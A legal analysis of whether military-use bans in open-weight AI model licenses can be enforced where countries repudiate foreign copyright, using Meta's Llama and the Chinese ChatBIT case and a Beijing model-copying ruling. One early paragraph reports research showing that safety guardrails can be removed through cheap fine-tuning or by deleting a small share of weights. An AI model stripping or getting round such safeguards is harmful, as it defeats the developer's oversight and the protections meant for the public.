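# Can Use Restrictions on Released Model Weights Be Enforced Where Foreign Intellectual Property Is Repudiated?

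## What a use restriction rests on, and how a state can remove it

Some companies that build large AI models publish the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without the developer's involvement. The download usually comes with a license, and many of these licenses contain use restrictions, terms that forbid uses such as weapons development, surveillance or military work. Often a separate acceptable use policy lists the forbidden uses, and the license incorporates it by reference.

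A use restriction depends on a court willing to enforce it, and some courts will not. Governments have at various times suspended, overridden or declined to enforce the intellectual property rights of some or all foreigners. Repudiation here means any of these steps. How far a ban on military use can still be enforced in a country that has repudiated these rights depends on the ban's legal basis and on which step the country took.

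### Why nobody can switch off a downloaded model

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes weights as arrays of numbers, often billions of them, that hold the formula for turning an input into an output. A separate program, the inference software, carries out the arithmetic. Withholding that program would not keep people from running the model, because anyone with the weights can usually write a replacement fairly easily.

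A developer that wants to keep control hosts the model instead. The weights stay on its own servers, and users send requests to those servers through a web page or a programming interface, so the developer can review what an account is doing and close it. This works wherever the user lives and doesn't require a court order, so a foreign government could not reopen closed accounts by suspending American copyrights.

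Released weights offer nothing comparable. The copy runs on the user's hardware, and the developer may never learn of it. *Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 alert from the law firm Cooley, presents this as a selling point for companies. They can run the model entirely inside an environment they control, without sending prompts or data to a third party, and an arms manufacturer can do the same.

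Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and the released weights retain that training, but it is easy to undo. Henderson and Lemley cite one experiment in which less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of new examples) through OpenAI's own customization service produced a version of ChatGPT with no safety guardrails, and another in which deleting three percent of a model's weights could remove its guardrails. Users who have the weights can make such changes at leisure. Henderson and Lemley know of no reliable way to prevent this, though researchers are working on methods to make it harder.

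Revoking the license does little to physically prevent use either. California's AI Transparency Act, as they describe it, requires a provider to revoke a third party's license within 96 hours of discovering that the third party has disabled the system's ability to mark its output as AI-made. The third party must then stop using the system. But if the model is on the third party's own machines, revocation changes only the legal position. The file stays there, and the developer still has to ask a court for help.

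### Four things a restriction can stand on

Suppose a developer in the United States publishes weights under a license that forbids military use. A firm in another country downloads them and fine-tunes the model to help an army choose what to strike. If the developer objects, what legal grounds does it have?

A developer trying to enforce a use restriction would probably rely on copyright first. Copyright gives an author exclusive rights over certain acts, chiefly copying and adapting, but no general right to decide what people do with a lawful copy. For example, a cookbook's author cannot use copyright to stop a buyer from cooking for soldiers. A ban on military use therefore has to work indirectly. A firm cannot download or fine-tune the model without copying it, copying needs permission, and the license gives permission only on terms that include the ban.

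The developer's legal claim against a user who breaks the ban depends on whether the license frames it as a condition or a covenant. A condition is a term on which the permission depends, so a user who breaches it can fall outside the license and infringe copyright. A covenant is a promise the user makes in exchange for the permission, so a user who breaches it keeps the permission and the developer can sue only for breach of contract. American courts worked out the difference in disputes over open-source software.

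Copyright is useful to a developer that has released its weights publicly because it binds even people who have no agreement with the developer. It applies whether the firm got the weights from the developer, a mirror site or a former employee. But whether weights qualify for copyright is disputed. Henderson and Lemley think they probably do not, in which case a condition on their use cannot rest on copyright.

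A contract can restrict use without relying on copyright, though American law may refuse to let it forbid copying that copyright law permits. The larger weakness here is that a contract requires an agreement. Henderson and Lemley write that terms of service bind, at most, the parties who deal with the company. A firm that took the weights from a third party may never have agreed to anything. Developers try to close this gap with a flow-down clause, which requires each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next. The clause works only if everyone in the chain complies. If someone passes the weights on without the terms, the developer has a contract claim against that person, who may be a student with no money, and perhaps none against the firm building the targeting system.

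Control of access is the strongest support for a use restriction on a hosted model, but the developer loses most of that control when it releases the weights. It cannot take the weights back, though it can refuse the firm its next model and close any hosted accounts the firm still has.

Public law is the remaining support and, unlike the others, does not depend on the license. Export controls, sanctions and criminal statutes forbid conduct regardless of what a private party has permitted. The government brings the case, and the developer need not own anything. Henderson and Lemley give a domestic example. Image-generation models such as Stable Diffusion almost universally come with terms that would prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, and users have made such images in large numbers. As of 2025, no developer had sued over this or any other breach of its model's terms.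 The San Francisco City Attorney, however, used a California statute to sue the owners of websites that misused open models. Henderson and Lemley would rather see harmful uses forbidden by legislation than by what they call "private fiat". But an American statute does not give American officials the power to enforce it at a foreign laboratory.

Four questions then fix the developer's position in any particular country:

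1. Which right does the developer rely on?
2. Whom could it sue, and in which court?
3. What does the state's measure take away?
4. What still binds the user afterwards?

### Copyright is national, and treaties connect the pieces

The second and third questions depend on copyright being territorial. The U.S. Copyright Office's *International Copyright Relations of the United States* opens by stating that no "international copyright" automatically protects an author's work around the world. *A Handbook on the WTO TRIPS Agreement* (Taubman, Wager and Watal) explains that intellectual property rights are valid only in the jurisdiction where the owner registered or otherwise acquired them. A developer that releases weights worldwide therefore holds, at best, separate national copyrights, and the law of the country where the copying happens decides whether it infringes. If the firm downloads and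 fine-tunes the weights at home, its home law governs. If it rents servers in Germany for the fine-tuning, German law governs the copies on those servers, and the developer has a second and probably more favorable place to sue.

Left to themselves, states could protect their own authors and let everyone copy the foreigners'. Two treaties stand in the way.

The older is the Berne Convention of 1886, which the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, administers. It protects nationals of member countries, and other authors who publish a work in a member country first or within thirty days of first publishing it elsewhere. Article 5 requires each member to give these authors the same rights as its own nationals (national treatment), plus certain rights that the convention itself guarantees. Authors need not register or complete any other formality. Article 5 also leaves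 the extent of protection and the means of redress to the law of the country where the author claims protection.

So under the treaty, the American developer has to rely on the foreign statute and is entitled to equal treatment under it. How much this helps depends on the country. North Korea has belonged to the Berne Convention since 2003, and on paper it owes an American author whatever protection it grants a North Korean one.

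The second treaty is TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which sets the minimum protection that members must give one another's nationals. The organization has 166 members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2026). Article 9 of the agreement, reproduced on the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement* page, requires every member to follow the substantive articles of Berne, except on authors' moral rights. The US patent office's page *Trade-related aspects of IP rights* lists national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment among the agreement's principles. Under most-favoured-nation treatment, an advantage that a member gives to one country's nationals must, with some exceptions, go to all other members' nationals. A government that strips rights from the nationals of a few hostile countries departs from both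 principles, because it treats those nationals worse than its own and worse than other foreigners.

The important provision for software is Article 10 of TRIPS. Its first paragraph requires members to protect computer programs as literary works, whether in source code (which people write) or object code (which machines run). Its second paragraph protects compilations of data if the selection or arrangement of their contents is an intellectual creation, but this protection does not extend to the data themselves. Article 9 excludes mathematical concepts as such from copyright.

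Weights fit awkwardly here. They resemble a program because they are a machine-readable file that determines what a computer does, but they also resemble bare data because they are billions of numbers that no person chose or arranged. The negotiators of the early 1990s did not have to decide between the two, and the text does not settle the question. The inference code that a developer ships with the weights is a program on any reading, so the developer's claim to that code is much safer. That claim is also much less valuable, because the firm can easily write its own code.

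If weights fall outside both Article 10 and the local copyright statute, a country can comply fully with both treaties while the firm copies the weights freely. Repudiating foreign copyright would then take nothing from the developer, who had no copyright in the weights in that country.

Even where the treaties apply, they bind states. The American developer cannot sue a foreign government at the WTO and has to persuade the US government to bring a dispute there. Berne is weaker still, because Article 33 lets one member take another to the International Court of Justice but also lets members opt out of the court's jurisdiction. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* records opt-outs by Cuba, Egypt, India and North Korea, among others. A breach of either treaty also doesn't automatically give the developer a claim against the firm.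 Unless the local courts apply treaties directly, they will follow the local statute, including any changes the government has just made to it.

### Four ways to be without protection

The statement that a country "ignores" foreign intellectual property can describe at least four legal situations, and the developer in the example has different options in each.

A state can suspend the rights by declaring, in a statute or decree, that the copyrights of certain foreigners have no effect, perhaps for a fixed period or for certain kinds of work. While the suspension lasts, the firm can lawfully copy at home without the developer's permission, so the condition attached to that permission does not matter. A suspension may or may not breach the state's treaty obligations, since the WTO sometimes authorizes one as trade retaliation and TRIPS contains a security exception that governments can invoke.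 A measure that mentions only copyright leaves a private contract between the firm and the developer formally intact, but a judge in that country might not enforce the contract against a firm that supplies the country's own army.

Under a compulsory license, the owner keeps the copyright but loses the power to refuse permission. The state grants permission instead, usually for a fee. Berne allows this in a few areas, such as broadcasting and the recording of music. An appendix lets developing countries license translations and reproductions if they make the necessary declaration and follow detailed terms, which include compensation. None of these provisions deals with software, and Article 13 of TRIPS limits other exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the right holder.

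A compulsory license can be as destructive to a use restriction as suspension, although it looks like the mildest of the four because the owner gets paid. The firm now gets its permission from the state, so the developer's ban on military use carries over only if the state copies it into the new license. A government that wants the model for its armed forces has good reason to leave the ban out. A developer that gave its weights away for free and cared only about the restriction would receive some money but lose the restriction.

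A state can also keep foreign copyrights in its statutes but not enforce them. Courts dismiss the cases or leave them pending, and the police don't pursue them. This can breach the treaties as well, since Berne obliges its members to adopt the measures necessary to apply it. But the developer's position is better than it looks, because the firm is still infringing and a change of government or policy could expose it to liability. A court in another country, if it agreed to hear the case and applied the law of the place of copying, would also find infringement, whereas it would find none after a valid suspension. Inside the country, there may be no practical difference between non-enforcement and suspension, which is presumably why people confuse them.

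Finally, a state may never have owed the protection at all. Here there is no measure to challenge, and the main example is Iran.

### Iran

Iran takes part in the international patent and trademark system but not the copyright system. WIPO (2025), in its membership list of August 22, 2025, shows Iran as a member of the organization since 2002 and a party to the Paris Convention, which covers patents and trademarks, but not to the Berne Convention, which covers copyright. The Dutch Treaty Database, which includes an accession that took effect as late as November 2025, also does not list Iran as a party to the current version of Berne. AGIP's *Iran Officially Joins the Strasbourg and Vienna Agreements on Intellectual Property* reported two accessions in November 2025, both to agreements on how to classify patents and trademarks.

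TRIPS does not bind Iran, because Iran is not a member of the WTO. The treaty tracker AMP EID lists it as an observer on its country page, *Iran (Islamic Republic of)*. The WTO's governing council set up a working party to examine Iran's application to join on May 26, 2005, but according to a copy of the WTO's *Iran* page archived in 2014, the working party had not yet met.

Iran has no bilateral arrangement with the United States to make up for this. The June 2018 edition of the U.S. Copyright Office's country list marks Iran as "None", which it defines as no known copyright relations with the United States. The edition is eight years old, but Iran is still outside Berne and the WTO, which largely explains the entry. Eritrea, Ethiopia and Iraq had the same entry in 2018, and all three were still outside Berne in August 2025.

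Iran's copyright law largely covers works released inside the country, so it would ordinarily not protect American weights released on an American download site. An Iranian developer can still gain protection throughout the Berne union by publishing first in a member country, or by publishing there within thirty days of a release at home. If a country outside the union fails to protect a member's authors adequately, Article 6 of the convention says the member may restrict its protection of works by that country's nationals, unless those nationals live in a member country. Article 6 does not allow such restrictions against nationals of another member.

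If the targeting firm is in Tehran, the developer cannot rely on copyright for what the firm does inside Iran, even if the license carefully frames its ban as a condition. If the firm accepted the license, the developer could sue for breach of contract, most plausibly in an American court, but would then have to find assets outside Iran to collect. Iran's government has not taken the developer's copyright away, because it never granted it, and an American complaint that Iran had violated Berne or TRIPS would fail at the outset. The firm is still bound by any contract it made and by any American export controls and sanctions that apply, which the US government can enforce without relying on the developer's license.

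## Meta's Llama license and the Chinese military chatbot

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a chatbot on Llama, a family of language models that Meta publishes for download. Meta's terms forbade military use. China belongs to both the Berne Convention and the WTO, and it had not suspended American copyrights. The obstacles Meta faced therefore existed without any repudiation, which makes the case a baseline.

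### The license and its versions

Meta has rewritten the Llama license several times, and Meta's legal position depends on which version a user received. It released the first model, spelled LLaMA, in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, and almost anyone could download it and use it commercially. The main terms of the *LLaMA License Agreement*, which covers the first model, and the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* compare as follows.

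| | First LLaMA | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Clicking "I Accept" or using the software | Clicking "I Accept", or using or distributing any part of the materials |
| Permitted use | Non-commercial research | Research and commercial use |
| Military ban | In the license itself | In an acceptable use policy that the license incorporates |
| Effect of a breach | The license ends automatically | Meta may end the license, and the user must then delete the model |
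| Law and courts | California law, courts in San Mateo County | California law, California courts only |

The wording of the first license favors Meta. The license grants permission "subject to your compliance with" several sections, one of which contains the military ban, so the ban looks like a condition. The ban covers using, modifying or copying the model for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology", and surveillance is listed separately. The restrictions also outlast the license, so a user who has lost permission is still bound by the promise to follow them.

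Llama 2's license is looser. Meta grants the rights outright and separately requires the user to obey the law and follow the acceptable use policy, which reads more like a covenant than a condition. The license does contain a clear condition for companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out. Such a company is "not authorized to exercise any of the rights" until Meta agrees. A defendant could argue from this contrast that Meta knew how to make permission depend on a term, and did so for its largest competitors but not for military users.

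The Llama 2 policy bans activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, and its examples include "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". It no longer mentions surveillance by name. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same military ban, and the Llama 4 policy keeps it and adds a ban on removing the model's safety measures. Meta also reused the Llama 2 clauses on termination and courts, unchanged, for Llama 3.2 and in its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*.

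### ChatBIT

The Reuters story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, November 1, 2024), concerned a June 2024 paper in which six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a model for gathering and processing military intelligence. Pomfret and Pang counted three institutions behind the paper, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) leading research body. The abstract of *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists four affiliations: the Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University and two institutes of the Academy.

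The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot also derived from Llama, on questions about military knowledge. ChatBIT scored about 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both metrics count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so they are a poor measure of whether the answer is true. An advantage of this size is also unsurprising, because ChatBIT had trained on military dialogue and Vicuna-13B had not.

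Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used in ordinary training. Reuters could not establish whether the army had put ChatBIT into service, but the researchers wrote that they would explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

Zhang and colleagues write that they used "LLaMA-13B", which is almost certainly the first Llama model rather than Llama 2. The Reuters text in the *Daily Maverick* gives "Llama 2 13B" with a release date of February 2023, but Meta did not release Llama 2 until July. The version that OODA Loop reproduced refers to an earlier Llama 13B. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) connects the model with Llama 2 but cites Meta's February 2023 paper, which introduced the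 first Llama.

The license for the first Llama model had no separate acceptable use policy, so Meta would rely on the stronger ban in the license itself. But Meta had offered that model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks of its release someone had leaked the weights as a torrent, a file that users download from one another. The ChatBIT team may have applied to Meta for access, or they may have used a leaked copy without ever dealing with Meta.

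Other Chinese military work used Llama 2. Cheung describes a paper from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state aircraft maker, on jamming enemy radar during air combat. Llama 2 chose the general settings for the jamming, and a second AI system, trained by trial and error, adjusted tactics from moment to moment. In a simulation, the two systems together raised the score for jamming strategies by roughly 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at a science institute of the arms manufacturer NORINCO, which is under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in military exercises.

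These projects fit the policy's description of military use at least as well as a question-answering tool does. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a security company's later assessment, found it very likely that the PLA and China's defense industry had used models from foreign companies to develop intelligence tools.

### How Meta responded

Meta did not dispute that the ban applied. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Nover writes in *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that Meta also said it had taken some action against the developers, without specifying what. The company called the role of a "single, and outdated" American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI.

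Whatever action Meta took, it could not have disabled ChatBIT. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless users send them to Meta or publish them. Meta learned of ChatBIT because the researchers published a paper.

A few days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that the US government and its contractors could use Llama for national security. Fortune (2024) remarked that the timing was awkward. heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* lists Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir and Oracle among the companies involved, and reports that Oracle was adapting Llama to aircraft maintenance documents. The ban remained for everyone else, though in its FAQ Meta invites government agencies considering a prohibited use to contact it, and promises to consider requests case by case. These exceptions do not give the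 PLA permission, since an owner can license one army and refuse another. But they make the ban look more like a choice of customers than a general safety rule, and a court in Beijing might take that into account.

### The takedown notices of 2023

Meta had already tried to control the first LLaMA through copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American statute, protects a website from liability for its users' infringements if, among other things, it removes material after the copyright owner sends a notice. The owner does not have to go to court first.

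In March 2023 Meta (2023) sent such a notice to GitHub, where programmers share code. The notice targeted llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the leaked weights, and covered a network of 403 repositories in all. Meta said it owned the copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA, so it did not need to show that anyone had accepted a license.

The notices did not contain the leak. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the takedowns. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, an affected user may send a counter notice, and GitHub then restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant reports that it has started legal action. To keep llama-dl offline against a determined user, Meta would have had to sue and defend its claim to own a copyright in weights. Losing would have shown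 everyone else that the claim was bad, and the torrent would have remained available even if Meta had won.

Legal notices can still work on people who prefer not to fight them. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that the Heretic project withdrew its modified Llama models after receiving one. But if a military laboratory keeps its copy on its own machines, Meta has no host to notify.

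### Did the researchers agree to anything?

If Meta sued over ChatBIT, it could plead breach of contract without having to prove that it owns the weights. The plaintiff would be Meta Platforms, Inc., the American parent company, which both licenses name as the other party for users in China. It would first have to show that it had a contract with somebody.

According to Henderson and Lemley, the Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court for a region that includes California, treats "clickwrap" terms, which a user must agree to before proceeding, as enforceable, but not "browsewrap" terms, which are merely posted somewhere on a site and declare visitors bound by them. Pages that state, near a button, that pressing it means accepting the terms fall in between. Meta's official download pages for Llama now use a clickwrap, and the Llama 2 page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face also collects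 the user's contact information, so Meta would have some record of who agreed.

If one of the three authors at the Beijing Institute of Technology had applied for LLaMA and clicked "I Accept", Meta would have a contract with that person, and with the institute if the person had authority to bind it, but not automatically with the Academy of Military Science. But the first license also forbids a user to "permit, assist or cause any third party" to do what it prohibits, so the person who clicked would breach it by helping the Academy's researchers, even if those researchers had agreed to nothing.

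A team that used the leaked copy is harder to bind. Under both licenses, using the model counts as agreeing to the terms. For someone who never saw the terms, this is weaker than a browsewrap agreement, which treats use of a website as consent to the terms posted there, because no website was involved. Meta lost a related argument in 2024, in its suit against the data company Bright Data over the scraping of Facebook and Instagram. A federal court in California held that Meta's terms did not cover Bright Data's collection of public information without logging in. Someone who torrented the weights is in much the same position, though Meta could respond that it never made the LLaMA weights public.

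Mirrors are an intermediate case between the official page and the torrent. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing. Other uploaders keep it. A Llama 2 repository on the Chinese platform OpenI includes Meta's license, so a researcher who downloads the model there can at least read the terms. An American judge might treat using the model with knowledge of the terms as acceptance. The counterargument is that the researcher got the file from the mirror and needed nothing from Meta, so there was no bargain to accept. For the same reason, Meta could not solve the problem by sending the license to Beijing now. Llama 2's license requires anyone who redistributes the model to include a copy of the license, but that requirement binds only the uploader.

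Without a contract, Meta also could not rely on the clause that sends disputes to California. It would have to show that researchers in Beijing had enough connection with California for the state's courts to hear the case.

Sovereign immunity could also block a suit against the Academy. The Academy belongs to the PLA, and the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally shields foreign states and their agencies from suit in American courts, with exceptions for commercial activity and for states that waive their immunity. Meta could argue that downloading software under a commercial company's license is commercial, or that accepting the California clause was a waiver. The Academy would reply that military research is plainly governmental, and that a junior researcher cannot waive a state's immunity by clicking a button. Meta would have a much simpler case against the individual who accepted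 the license, though immunity could come up there too if that person was acting for the state.

### Federal copyright law could block the contract claim

A contract claim rests on state law, here California's. Section 301(a) of the federal Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law rights equivalent to the exclusive rights in copyright, so states cannot add to the control that Congress gave authors. If a developer's contract gives it rights equivalent to copyright, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the claim.

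Federal appeals courts disagree on when that happens. Most ask whether the state-law claim requires an extra element that changes its nature. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a contract between two parties is enforceable because it binds only those who agree to it, and so is not equivalent to a copyright, which binds everyone. Many courts follow this view, under which almost every license survives.

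The Second Circuit in New York took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it could not sue for infringement. The court held that its contract claim was really about copying and rejected it. Henderson and Lemley put the Sixth Circuit, and perhaps the Ninth, on the same side as the Second. Meta chose California as its forum, where the question is unsettled.

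If copyright doesn't protect weights, preemption is probably a bigger problem. Courts regularly apply preemption to uncopyrightable material within the general subject matter of copyright, because otherwise a company could use a contract to recreate a right that Congress withheld. The Eleventh Circuit has ruled differently on a claim over ideas, in a decision that Henderson and Lemley hope other courts will ignore.

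Meta's best argument for its ban on military use is that copyright includes no right to decide what a program is used for. A promise not to use the model for an army is then different in kind from a ban on copying, and should survive preemption even under the Second Circuit's approach. The researchers' best answer is that their alleged breach consisted of fine-tuning, which makes a modified version of the model, and the Copyright Act gives copyright owners exclusive control over modified versions. Meta would do well to complain about the use of the finished chatbot and say as little as possible about how the researchers made it. But the published paper is mostly about how they made it, and nobody outside China seems to know whether the army used the result.

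Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful use to hold up better than bans on competing with the developer, though they doubt that either is enforceable. By that distinction alone, the military ban seems to be among the license's more enforceable terms.

### What could Meta recover?

Meta gave the model away, so it lost no license fee. California law measures contract damages by the loss that the breach caused and does not allow punitive damages for a breach alone. Meta could claim harm to its reputation or the cost of responding to the news. But the defense would cite Meta's own statement that the affair was irrelevant, and probably Pineau's doubts about ChatBIT's capabilities. If a court found a breach but no provable loss, it could award nominal damages.

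Neither license fixes an amount payable for a breach, but the first requires the user to cover Meta's losses, including legal fees, in any claim or investigation that arises from the user's violation. If American officials had investigated Meta over ChatBIT, Meta might have passed those costs on to the user. The Llama 2 license requires this only for claims by third parties.

Meta would presumably want to stop the use more than it would want the money. A California court could order the defendants to stop and, under Llama 2's termination clause, to delete the model, but it could punish disobedience only if the defendants or their property came within its reach. AVIC is a more promising target than the ChatBIT team because it has owned aviation businesses in the United States, including the aircraft maker Cirrus. But Meta would have to overcome AVIC's claim to immunity as a state company,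 both from suit and, separately, from seizure of its property.

### Taking the judgment to Beijing

No general rule of international law requires a country to enforce another country's civil judgments. Each country decides under its own statutes and any treaties it has joined. China's Civil Procedure Law allows a court to recognize a foreign judgment under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, which roughly means that the other country's courts would do the same for a Chinese judgment. The United States and China have no treaty on civil judgments, so Meta would rely on reciprocity.

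Chinese courts do sometimes recognize American judgments. In 2017 a court in Wuhan recognized a Los Angeles judgment over a failed sale of company shares, citing an earlier decision in which a California federal court had enforced a Chinese judgment. A Shanghai court recognized an Illinois judgment the following year. An ordinary American creditor with a money judgment now has a reasonable case for having it recognized in China.

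Chinese courts refuse to recognize a foreign judgment that violates the basic principles of Chinese law or harms the country's sovereignty, security or public interest. A judgment for Meta that penalized researchers for helping the army, or ordered the army to delete its software, would give them grounds to refuse. They also refuse if the defendant did not receive proper notice of the case. China does not accept service of foreign lawsuits by mail, so Meta would have to send its papers through the Chinese Ministry of Justice. Under the treaty on service, a state may decline a request that it thinks would infringe its sovereignty or security, so Beijing could hold up the case at the start.

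The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which obliges its members to recognize many of one another's civil judgments, does not help Meta. As of mid-2025, China had not signed it, and the United States had signed but not ratified it. Even if both joined, Article 2 excludes intellectual property. Meta could reasonably argue that its judgment concerned breach of contract, not intellectual property, but the same article also excludes the activities of armed forces. Meta would find that exclusion very hard to avoid in a case against the Academy's researchers.

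A second treaty, the Hague Choice of Court Convention of 2005, looks like a better fit. It covers judgments from a court that the parties gave exclusive jurisdiction, as Llama 2's license gives California's courts, and it does not exclude copyright disputes. China and the United States have both signed it, but as of mid-2025 neither had ratified it.

Meta could have avoided some of this by writing arbitration into the license. The United States and China both belong to the New York Convention of 1958, which requires members to enforce foreign arbitral awards with limited exceptions. One exception is public policy, so a Chinese court might still refuse to enforce an award against military researchers. But an award against a private Chinese company that had broken some other term would be considerably easier to collect on than a court judgment.

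Meta never sued, which is unsurprising given these odds. Henderson and Lemley thought in 2025 that the first suits over responsible-use terms were probably coming, but none appears to have followed.

China's government took no legal remedy away from Meta in this case. If it had suspended American copyrights the day before the researchers began, Meta's contract claim would have had the same weaknesses, and a California judgment would have met the same objections. Meta could have lost only the option of a copyright suit in a Chinese court, which would not require proof that the researchers clicked to accept the license or recognition of a foreign judgment. Meta had that option only if Chinese copyright law protects model weights.

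## The Beijing ruling on a copied model, and whether weights can be owned

A state can suspend only a right that exists, and no Chinese court appears to have decided whether copyright covers weights. In 2025, a Beijing court upheld damages against a company for copying a rival's model, but on a legal basis other than copyright.

The Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided Douyin v. Yiruike on appeal on March 31, 2025. Douyin runs the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and Yiruike runs a photo and video app called B612. The Supreme People's Court later put the decision on a list of typical cases. The Supreme People's Court publishes such lists so that courts across the country apply the law consistently, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

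### How the court found copying

On June 15, 2020, Douyin launched a filter that turned a user's face into a comic character in real time. Seven weeks later Yiruike launched a "girl comic" filter with nearly identical results.

*人工智能3.0* (2025), a collection of essays on AI from the law firm Zhong Lun, describes how Douyin built its model. The company chose a style and hired artists to redraw more than 50,000 photographs in that style. It then changed the structure of CycleGAN, an open-source model that converts images from one style to another, and trained the modified model on the pairs of photographs and drawings. The developers repeatedly adjusted the structure, the weights and the training pairs, and the artists repaired by hand the flaws the model could not fix.

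The first evidence of copying was that the two filters produced similar comics from the same photograph, while another company's filter produced a clearly different one. 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室's *科技法治典型案例集*, an official Beijing collection of technology cases, reports that experts then compared the models and found them highly similar in structure, in the data in their convolutional layers (which pick out local patterns in an image), in resolution and in activation functions (which shape what each layer passes to the next). The experts also thought it unlikely that two companies had arrived at this design separately, because Douyin had tailored its model to one style of Japanese comic.

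Yiruike answered that an outside company had developed its model independently. The court required Yiruike to prove this, but Yiruike could not produce adequate records of the design, training data or tuning, or show any substantial difference between the models. Nobody proved how Yiruike had obtained Douyin's weights, though an expert said that a technician could extract and decrypt the model. The court inferred copying from Yiruike's opportunity to copy, the resemblance between the models and the lack of another explanation.

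### What the courts decided about copyright

The Beijing judgment did not decide whether copyright protects model weights. According to Zhong Lun, Douyin claimed copyright in the comic pictures and videos that its filter produced, not in the weights. The trial court, in Beijing's Chaoyang district, rejected that claim, and neither side appealed on the point, so the Intellectual Property Court did not rule on it. The headline of National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) therefore goes further than the judgment when it states that unfair-competition law can protect AI models and copyright law cannot.

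The trial court's reasoning still makes copyright in weights harder to claim. It held that a person does not create a work merely by gathering data or making a tool that generates things, and it classed the training of Douyin's model as making a tool. The Zhong Lun essay objects that a programmer who writes photo-editing software with a comic filter also makes a tool, yet copyright protects software. It suggests that a model's structure, which people define in source code, might qualify for some protection by analogy.

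The essay is more doubtful that weights can be owned, and it uses a simple equation to explain why. A programmer who writes y = ax + b into a program also chooses the values of a and b. A developer who trains a model chooses only the form of the equation and supplies many pairs of x and y, and the training process finds a and b. The firm building a targeting system wants the values that training finds, and it could often rewrite the structure from a published description.

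### The unfair-competition finding

Yiruike lost under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to act in good faith and observe commercial ethics. Courts can apply it to conduct that no more specific rule covers. The Intellectual Property Court first found that the two companies competed directly, since both offered apps for taking photos and videos, and that neither the specialized intellectual property statutes nor the law's list of specific unfair practices covered Yiruike's conduct.

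Douyin had invested heavily in the model, which had brought it users and income, and the court treated this advantage as a legally protected interest. It found that Yiruike had violated a recognized norm of the AI business by directly using weights that someone else had trained, without permission. The copying harmed Douyin because Yiruike's filter could easily replace Douyin's. The court added that tolerating such free-riding would weaken the incentive to develop models.

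Douyin asked for 5 million yuan in damages, about 240,000 yuan in costs, and orders to stop the infringement and undo its effects. The trial court awarded 1.5 million yuan (about $200,000) in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, and dismissed the remaining claims. The appeal court upheld the judgment.

IP Helpdesk (2025), a European Commission advice service for businesses, says the case established that a model's structure and parameters can be protected. It did, but the protection is much narrower than ownership. An owner can object to copying by anyone, whereas Douyin had to show that this defendant had treated it unfairly and harmed its business. The Beijing collection's own commentary, supplied by the city's High People's Court, warns judges against stretching the general clause and says they should accept similarities that result from public research or legitimate improvement.

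### The American case against copyright in weights

Henderson and Lemley give two reasons why American copyright law probably does not cover weights. One is that no human author sets their values. The U.S. Copyright Office requires a person to exercise creative control over a work and actually form its expressive elements. It compares prompting an image generator to giving instructions to an artist, since the user describes the picture but the machine determines how the description is carried out. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is much the same. Developers can, for example, give a model a particular political outlook by collecting texts that express it and updating the weights until the model tends to agree, but the training process determines each number.

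Their other reason is that weights are functional. The Copyright Act does not protect any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", whatever form it takes, and courts have refused to protect the purely functional parts of software.

Henderson and Lemley themselves give a good reply to this second argument. In most of the software cases, the defendant had copied one functional element, such as an interface, and written the rest of the program from scratch. Someone who downloads weights copies the whole file exactly. American courts treat exact copying of object code as infringement even though people cannot read the code, as a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983. A developer could argue that if object code qualifies for copyright even though only a machine can use it, a file of weights should too.

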